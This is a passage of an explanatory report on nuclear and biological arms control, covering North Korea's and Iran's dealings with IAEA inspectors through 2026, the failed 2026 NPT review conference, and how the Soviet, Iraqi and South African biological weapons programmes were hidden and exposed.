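North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It claimed to have extracted a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors soon found from their samples that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared waste sites, and North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

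In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. But North Korea could have shelled Seoul in retaliation, and the two governments negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors confirmed that the plutonium freeze held for eight years. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, with equipment that came partly from Khan. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

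On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. China, which has a veto, preferred talks. The council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea had tested five more devices by the end of 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

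Safeguards worked in North Korea, where inspectors found the cheating more than a decade before the first nuclear test, but the response failed. Once North Korea had plutonium, a powerful neighbour unwilling to see it collapse, and a way to hurt South Korea, no penalty that other states were willing to impose was severe enough to stop it.

### Iran, from agreement to war

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its work has always been peaceful. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed four rounds of sanctions over the next four years, but Iran kept enriching. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed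 to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them within months.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to at most 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of it, and apply the Additional Protocol, in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the main limits were temporary and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching to 60%, which takes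 little further work to raise to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, and that the two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of the old UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in November, after the board passed another critical resolution.

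The director general, Rafael Grossi, attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the governments had not reached a settlement by mid-November.

On 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any penalty (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

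### What inspectors know about Iran's uranium

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency concluded that inspectors could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, but it did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. The table draws on the IAEA's June report and on accounts of the November report in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* and The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The statement about repairs comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

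| Subject | What the IAEA can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | Iran had about 440.9 kg when the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the rest is an estimate. | Where it is now, and how much survived |
| Less enriched uranium | Iran had about 8,599.6 kg in the gas form used for enrichment. | Where it is now, and how much survived |
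| Bombed sites | By October 2026 there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them. | What is inside them |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it in 2025. | Exactly where it is, and whether it contains nuclear material |
| Centrifuges | Inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021. | How many Iran has, and whether it is making more |
| Bushehr power station | Inspectors visited in June and September 2026. | |

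The uranium enriched to 60% matters most. Iran's 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold is 25 kg per weapon, so this would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site, which would be nearly enough for five. In early 2026, satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. By November, inspectors had gone 17 months without a check they are supposed to make every month.

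The war also prevented the inspectors from seeing the new Isfahan plant. They were due to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing.

Iran says it cannot restore normal inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the requests to see the damaged sites were probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The suspicion is convenient for a government that may have something to hide, but an inspector's report on what survived would indeed be useful to anyone planning another strike. The State Department has made the problem worse by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The IAEA replies that Iran's safeguards agreement has no provision for suspension under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to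 let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Without inspectors, each government must rely on its own intelligence. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that this leaves negotiators with no agreed facts to start from. A future agreement to cap Iran's uranium would also need a starting figure that both sides accept, and only inspectors could supply one.

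### Do sanctions and strikes stop programmes?

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, even though sanctions have a poor record against the states they are imposed on. North Korea tested a bomb and Iran enriched uranium to 60% despite sanctions. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Governments that depended on the United States could see what they would lose by starting a weapons programme, and mostly did not start one. Those that did had little to lose from American sanctions, or doubted that Washington would impose them, so they were the hardest to stop.

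Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes, and sanctions stop one. An observer who counts only imposed sanctions sees one success in five, but the policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Miller supports the argument with statistics showing that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start programmes after the policy changed, and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. But countries dependent on the United States are often its allies, and may have felt safe enough without a bomb. The United States has also been inconsistent in carrying out its threat. It cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Still, Miller's explanation fits the record better than the view that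 sanctions fail. It implies that more sanctions on Iran may achieve little inside Iran but still affect other governments' decisions.

There are fewer cases of air strikes. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear programme and expanded it. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to build, and Syria is not known to have tried again. Syria depended on foreign help for its one important plant, and its civil war began less than four years after the strike. Iran, by contrast, has its own engineers and centrifuge factories, and a stock of enriched uranium.

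The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. They probably set back any attempt to make a bomb. But eight months later Trump went to war again for the same stated purpose, which suggests the first strikes had not achieved lasting success. Before those strikes, inspectors had been visiting Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. The strikes ended most of the outside world's ability to see whether Iran was enriching uranium.

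### What other governments may learn

People who defend the use of force argue that a rule nobody enforces will not last. If Iran can enrich uranium to 60%, refuse to explain itself and suffer only sanctions, its neighbours may decide that they need the same option. They add that inspectors disarmed Iraq only because it had lost a war.

The opposite argument is that using force persuades vulnerable governments to get the bomb quickly. NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi after Libya gave up its programme, and Russia invaded Ukraine after it gave up the weapons on its territory. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had stopped short of building a bomb, while nobody has invaded North Korea, which built one. Iranian lawmakers made this case when they introduced a bill during the war to leave the NPT. "The NPT has brought us no benefit," said Ebrahim Rezaei, a parliamentary spokesman, in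 Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. He added that membership had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers, but said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

The examples differ in ways that weaken this argument. Libya had no bomb to give up and was years from making one, so the programme could not have saved Gaddafi in 2003 and might not have done so by 2011. Ukraine could not have fired its missiles without codes held in Moscow. North Korea had artillery near Seoul and China's support while it was building its bomb, and few other governments have comparable protection. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60% is also what alarmed its enemies. A cautious government might conclude from Iran's experience that the most dangerous place to stop is just short of a weapon, and stay well away from that point.

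Even so, the argument can influence a frightened government whether or not it is sound, and the attacks on Iran have made it more persuasive. The attacks began one day after the IAEA's board issued its finding, before the Security Council had considered it. They also hit sites under safeguards, although IAEA members have declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. A state deciding how much to show inspectors must now consider that its enemies might use the information to choose targets.

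Force seems to have upheld the norm best in Iraq after 1991, where victory led to years of inspections. In Iran, force has so far reduced inspections. If Iran lets inspectors back in and they find all the uranium, the strikes will look much more like enforcement than they do now.

### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty. In 2000 they agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament and in 2010 on a plan of 64 actions, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). They failed to agree on a final document in 2015, in 2022 and again on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York.

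The main dispute was over a sentence that said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Iran had already accepted a legal duty not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the treaty, so the dispute was over whether the text should single it out. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

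The draft had become weak by then. It no longer included expressions of concern about North Korea's weapons or a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts the talks with those in 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement. This time several countries were prepared to block it, and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided.

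The failure did not change anyone's legal duties. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so it does not need a successful conference to stay in force. Safeguards agreements are separate contracts between each state and the IAEA. Inspectors returned to Bushehr ten days after the conference closed, and the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council that September. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty stayed in force each time.

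Members lost a chance to update their promises. The last plan they all accepted dates from 2010, before the Iran agreement, its collapse and the end of New START. States without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely partly because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promised progress on disarmament, and each failed conference gives them more reason to think they made a bad bargain. None has left the treaty over this, but resentment makes it harder to persuade them to accept stricter inspections or vote for sanctions.

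An Iranian withdrawal would do more damage than a failed conference. On 23 November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law on leaving the NPT if the leadership decided to, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran's basic safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran belongs to the treaty, so inspectors would lose their legal claim to see the missing uranium. In the 23 years since North Korea left, the members have never agreed on a penalty for a state that breaks the treaty's rules and then withdraws.

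## How did secret biological weapons programmes survive the treaty that banned them?

The BWC has no inspectors, so a government that wanted biological weapons only had to hide its programme from foreign spies and most of its own people, whereas North Korea and Iran had to hide their nuclear work from inspectors too. At least three signatories, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, hid biological weapons programmes.

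### The American renunciation and a treaty without inspections

In 1969 the United States had a stock of biological weapons and a research programme dating from the Second World War. The Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and herbicides, had made chemical and biological weapons unpopular, and in April the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of both. According to the U.S. State Department's index of official documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. The distinction mattered because the armed forces wanted to keep chemical weapons, so the government could give up biological weapons only if it treated the two separately.

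The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, his former colleague, studies that found biological weapons very risky and of limited use (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The president's science advisers recommended destroying the weapons. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, ordered plans for disposing of the stocks and limited future research to defence. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway. Nixon also wanted the credit, and told his staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

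Moral disapproval had made the programme embarrassing, but the decision was easy mainly because officials thought they were giving up very little. For the same reason, they accepted a treaty that nobody could check. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger told Nixon that on-site inspection could work only if it was extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Since biological weapons were of doubtful use, every agency was content with a complaints procedure. The treaty would also bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted on its own.

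This was reasonable if the Soviet government also thought the weapons were of little use. If it did not, the treaty gave it a chance to become the only great power with them.

Leitenberg (2014) says in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft treaty provided for on-site verification and that the two superpowers took it out. But Kissinger wrote in a memorandum that neither the British draft nor the Soviet one provided for it. The memorandum is the better evidence because he wrote it during the negotiations.

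The Soviet Union had insisted for years that a single treaty should cover both chemical and biological weapons, but on 30 March 1971 it suddenly proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, Guhin reported the change to Kissinger the same day and thought Moscow expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol before long. Nobody in Washington seems to have connected the proposal with Soviet plans for new weapons.

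### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of this work at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret. On either account, Soviet leaders decided to do what the treaty forbade before they signed it, not in response to a later threat.

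The expansion used genetic engineering, which was just becoming possible. A secret government order of 1971 created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. It worked alongside laboratories of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were reserve factories that could begin mass production within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States.

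Estimates of the programme's staff vary widely. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who now goes by Ken Alibek, has said that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people, about half of them at Biopreparat. Other estimates for Biopreparat alone range from 25,000 to 40,000. The figures differ partly because it is unclear who should count. Many employees made vaccines or studied ordinary diseases, and their work provided cover for those working on weapons. Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, employed about 4,200 people, of whom only around 30 were cleared to know officially about the offensive work.

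The secrecy worked in layers. Local people and junior staff were told that an institute did civilian research. Employees who could see that this was untrue were told that its work was defence against an enemy's biological weapons. Only a small group with "F" clearance officially knew that the weapons were meant for attack. Many others must have guessed, but guessing was dangerous and they had no documents to prove it.

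Zilinskas reports that the Soviet government classified this programme even more highly than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal and nuclear weapons were not. This is some of the clearest evidence that the norm affected Soviet behaviour, since the government was hiding a treaty violation as well as a military secret. Because of this secrecy, most diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad, and probably most of the General Staff, did not know the truth.

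### Why Soviet leaders broke the treaty

The main campaigner for the new programme was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented biochemist and rising member of the Communist Party who wanted money for biology and feared that Soviet research was falling far behind the West's. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that modern biology was vital to national defence. Former colleagues remember him explaining that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists who worked in the programme told him that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons and used them to gain funds and influence.

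Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s. Some Soviet officers thought the programme had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's advisers thought much the same about the American programme, and their view prevailed. But Smirnov could reply to the Soviet sceptics that genetic engineering would make the weapons much better, and that the Americans were bound to be trying it.

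Nobody outside this group had much reason or power to stop them. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military matters and left most decisions about weapons to the Ministry of Defence, which took advice from the people who would run the programme. He may also have welcomed the programme as a concession to colleagues who disliked his friendlier policy towards the United States. According to one account, he told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, but would continue "massive military programs".

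This history resembles Sagan's domestic politics model of nuclear programmes, but some Soviet scientists and officers may have believed in the foreign threat they invoked. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that his tour had been superficial. The KGB later told programme scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found these briefings crude. Senior intelligence officers had better information, but little reason to pass it on to people whose budgets depended on the threat.

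American agencies had encouraged the same belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

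Scholars disagree about whether this mattered. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it had no effect on the decision to violate the treaty. He notes that Soviet Central Committee papers never mention it. But the papers he obtained date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. His 2012 book with Zilinskas was less definite. According to a Federation of American Scientists review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in American cheating.

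The false messages probably did not cause the Soviet programme to expand. Ovchinnikov wanted funds and Smirnov wanted to save his organisation, whatever the Americans were doing. But the messages reached Moscow while Smirnov was trying to persuade sceptical officers, and a report of a secret American programme would have helped him. Only the documents from 1969 to 1971 could settle the question.

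In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite Nixon's order. Wampler thinks revelations like this probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. They must have made the KGB's briefings more convincing, but they cannot explain an expansion approved four years earlier.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the US government raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, during the first BWC review conference. The Soviet government denied the charge, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States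 to present the meat story in detail.

The Soviet account was plausible because anthrax occurs in farm animals in the region and people catch it from meat. Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, was among the American scientists who thought it might well be true. The US government had satellite pictures and reports from émigrés, but nothing that could convince a sceptic. A complaint to the Security Council was unlikely to succeed because the Soviet Union had a veto.

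The proof came from two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg. KGB officers had confiscated the hospital records, but the two had kept notes and tissue samples from their autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues published findings on 42 victims, whose injuries were concentrated in the chest. This showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in, because anthrax caught from eating meat usually attacks the gut.

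In 1992 and 1993, Meselson and his team interviewed victims' families in the city and worked out where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) shows that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, some of them reservists attending army classes there. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records show that the wind was blowing in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat sold around a city would not have produced this pattern.

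The process took 15 years, and Meselson's team could not have done its work while the Soviet Union existed. The leak was also an unusually favourable case for detection, since it killed dozens of people in a large city and the cases formed a pattern that could be mapped. It proved that the laboratory had held anthrax that could drift through the air, which the meat story had been invented to hide, but it revealed little about the other 40 or more sites.

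### Two defectors and an admission

Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 (in late October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). American intelligence on the programme had been poor until then. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the intelligence collected in the 1970s, when Biopreparat was being built, as "meager and often of dubious value".

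In the spring of 1990 Britain and the United States privately asked the Soviet government to end the programme. They raised it as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Soviet documents show he knew it did. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek describes taking a draft of the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew "none of what is written here is true".

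Gorbachev signed treaties that scrapped thousands of nuclear missiles and tanks, but he did not end the biological weapons programme. Leitenberg points out that he was struggling with food shortages, independence movements and the loss of eastern Europe, and had come to rely on hardliners in the army and the KGB. Military officials also lied to him about the programme. Washington and London kept the matter quiet, partly because they did not want to weaken him further. Unlike declaring missiles, admitting to biological weapons would have required Gorbachev to say that his country had been violating a treaty since 1975.

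In early 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued into that year. In April he ordered it to stop. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had led the Communist Party at the time. Alibek left for the United States in the autumn and described the programme he had helped to run.

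Alibek also recalls travelling to the United States in December 1991 with a Soviet delegation to inspect former weapons sites. He had believed for years that the Americans were cheating, but he changed his mind when he found buildings that were derelict or plainly used for something else. His superiors still wanted a report that accused the United States. Alibek later defected, and his account flatters his new country, but it suggests that such visits in the 1970s might have removed one of the programme's main justifications, at least for the people who sincerely believed it.

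### The failed inspections in Russia

More evidence from defectors convinced the American and British governments that work was continuing after Yeltsin's order. In September 1992 they and Russia signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised access to the military's biological sites. Teams visited some civilian facilities, but the agreement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to delay. They wanted to visit American military medical laboratories abroad, and insisted on settling definitions and rules for the visits before opening any of their own military sites. The talks stopped in 1996 without any inspection of Russia's three main military laboratories.

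Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but he left them in their posts, and they advised on the negotiations. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin never took much interest. Funding worked better than the agreement. American and European programmes paid former Biopreparat institutes to do civilian research, and in return the institutes let foreigners in to see their work. The armed forces did not need the money enough to accept such terms.

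### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Security Council required it to do so after the Gulf War. When Iraq restarted its weapons programme in 1985, it therefore went against a treaty it had signed but was not yet fully bound by. The ceasefire terms were binding and required Iraq to declare all its biological weapons to a new inspection body, the UN Special Commission. Iraq declared that it had none, and a few months later admitted only to some defensive research.

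Inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, several times. Iraqi officials told them that it made animal feed, and the equipment could have been used for that. The commission made progress when it asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. The answers showed that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, while its hospitals would have needed at most a few hundred kilograms a year. Iraqi officials could not explain the difference. On 1 July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced biological agents, but not that it had made weapons from them.

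Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he would reveal, admitted having filled bombs and missile warheads and handed over boxes of documents that it claimed Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. The trade records had forced the first admission before he left, though people often credit him with exposing the programme. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

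South Africa was a full member of the BWC when its armed forces began Project Coast in 1981. The project's official purpose was to protect South African soldiers in Angola against chemical attack. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it through companies that appeared to be private. The one responsible for biology, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, also did ordinary commercial work. Investigators found that the laboratory had supplied poisons to the security services for killing individual opponents of apartheid, but they found no biological weapon meant for the battlefield. The project employed a few hundred people at most, so it was far easier to hide than Biopreparat.

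In late 1992 President de Klerk learned of some of the project's activities from an internal inquiry into the armed forces. American and British diplomats complained about the project privately in 1994, shortly before Nelson Mandela took office. The public learned the details because the police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of selling drugs and found trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid period, held public hearings on the project in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

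| Programme | How the government hid it | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A civilian medical organisation, with layers of cover stories for the staff | Suspicion after the Sverdlovsk leak, then Pasechnik's defection | 14 years from the BWC's entry into force to the defection, 17 to Yeltsin's admission |
| Iraq | A plant said to make animal feed | Suppliers' sales records, then Kamel's defection | 10 years from the restart in 1985, the last four of them under UN inspection |
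| South Africa | Private companies with some real customers | An internal inquiry, foreign intelligence, then Basson's arrest | 11 years to the inquiry, 17 to the public hearings |

The BWC's own procedures exposed none of these programmes. Members later negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, telling the other governments that it would not improve their ability to verify compliance (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). Iraq's case can support either side of that argument. Inspectors there had far greater powers than any treaty would give them, yet they walked through the main plant without being able to prove what it was for. They eventually learned the truth because they could keep asking questions for four years.

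These cases may also make discovery look more likely than it is. All three programmes became public after their governments collapsed, lost a war or gave up power. A programme in a stable country, with no accident and no defector, would not appear in the table.

### What the norm changed

In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, said publicly that if enemies used gas or germs against his country, it was "fully prepared" to use them too. His colleagues thought this very indiscreet, since they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Biological weapons already carried some shame, but the Geneva Protocol, as many governments understood it, still allowed a threat to retaliate with them. After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, a Soviet leader could not make that threat without admitting that his country was violating the treaty.

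Secrecy took away much of the weapons' value to the Soviet Union. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, and it is hard to plan for its use when most of the officers who would do the planning are not allowed to know it exists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former scientists how the armed forces meant to use the weapons and got only educated guesses. Leitenberg adds that the weapons could have reached Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so Europe and China were the likelier targets. Secrecy probably made the weapons less likely to be used, although the reserve factories show that somebody took the possibility of a large war seriously.

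Secrecy also harmed Soviet citizens. The doctors in Sverdlovsk had to discover for themselves what was killing their patients, and nobody could openly inspect the programme for safety because it did not officially exist.

The prospect of inspection affected Soviet policy more than the treaty's ban did. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying the biological weapons stockpile, because it expected the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It planned to keep the research and the ability to produce more. The armed forces and Biopreparat repeatedly asked for extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, around the time of Pasechnik's defection.

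Yeltsin's admission did not last either. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about it. It would be simpler to say that the Soviet government had needed the weapons, as de Klerk said of South Africa's atomic bombs when he told parliament about them, but no Russian government has tried to defend biological weapons in that way.

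## Can a secret biological weapons programme be detected today?

The Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes came to light through defectors, a lost war and a police arrest. Governments still suspect one another of hiding such programmes, and the BWC has no inspectors to settle the matter. The fullest public accusations are in the US State Department's (2025) annual report on how well other countries keep their arms control agreements. The April 2025 edition covers 2024, and no later one seems to be public.

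### What the United States alleges

The State Department defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to obtain or keep biological agents for use as weapons. It accuses Russia and North Korea of having such programmes, and makes weaker claims about Iran and China.

| Country | American conclusion | Main evidence made public | Yearly declarations to other BWC members |
|---|---|---|---|
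| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Secrecy about the Soviet programme, and building work at a military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow | Files every year, with "nothing new to declare" on defensive research |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Technical ability, and efforts to obtain equipment that also has civilian uses | One in 1990, saying it had nothing to report, and none since |
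| Iran | Raises concerns. It has not given up its intention to do offensive research, but Washington does not know whether its leaders have ordered officials to keep that option open. | Research on toxins and related substances at institutes linked to the armed forces | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Raises concerns through its current research. Washington also cannot tell whether China got rid of an older programme, which it thinks ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. | Toxin research at military medical institutions | Every year since 1989, without mentioning the older programme |

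Journalists and politicians often wrongly shorten the State Department's findings to a list of four countries with biological weapons. The department does not claim that Iran has a programme today, as it defines the term. Part of the case against China is a lack of records, and China may have destroyed everything decades ago without telling anyone.

The public evidence is thin for all four, since the State Department keeps the rest classified. The case against Russia is the strongest, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and foreigners have never inspected the main military laboratories that ran it. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of new buildings at Sergiyev Posad, some with features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. But a country also needs this kind of laboratory to develop vaccines against those viruses.

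The published case against North Korea is mostly about what it could do. In 2015 state media showed Kim Jong Un touring a plant that was supposed to make biological pesticide, and an American analyst argued that it could also produce anthrax. North Korea denied this and sarcastically invited the whole US Congress to come and look. Similarly, the State Department says that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons, but the same must be true of a great many countries.

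All four governments deny having biological weapons, and American officials held no talks with Russia or Iran about the subject in 2024. The yearly declarations that members agreed to exchange in 1987 do not help much either, because they are voluntary in practice and nobody checks them. More than 110 of the 186 members filed one in 2024. Russia and China file every year, and most of the members that did not file in 2024 are not suspected of anything.

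### Russia's accusation about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Since 2005 the Pentagon had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, under a programme set up after the Cold War to secure dangerous materials in former Soviet states. Russia had also received money from that programme.

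Russia published lists of microbes that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed at the start of the invasion and called the lists proof of a cover-up. Biologists who read them, including some Russians, said the microbes came from ordinary public health collections. Destroying such samples is a sensible precaution when an army is approaching. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, though her office had no mandate or staff to investigate.

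Russia then used the BWC's complaints procedure. The treaty's members met in Geneva in September 2022 to hear the accusation and the American and Ukrainian replies, but they could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, the first time any country had done so under the BWC. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

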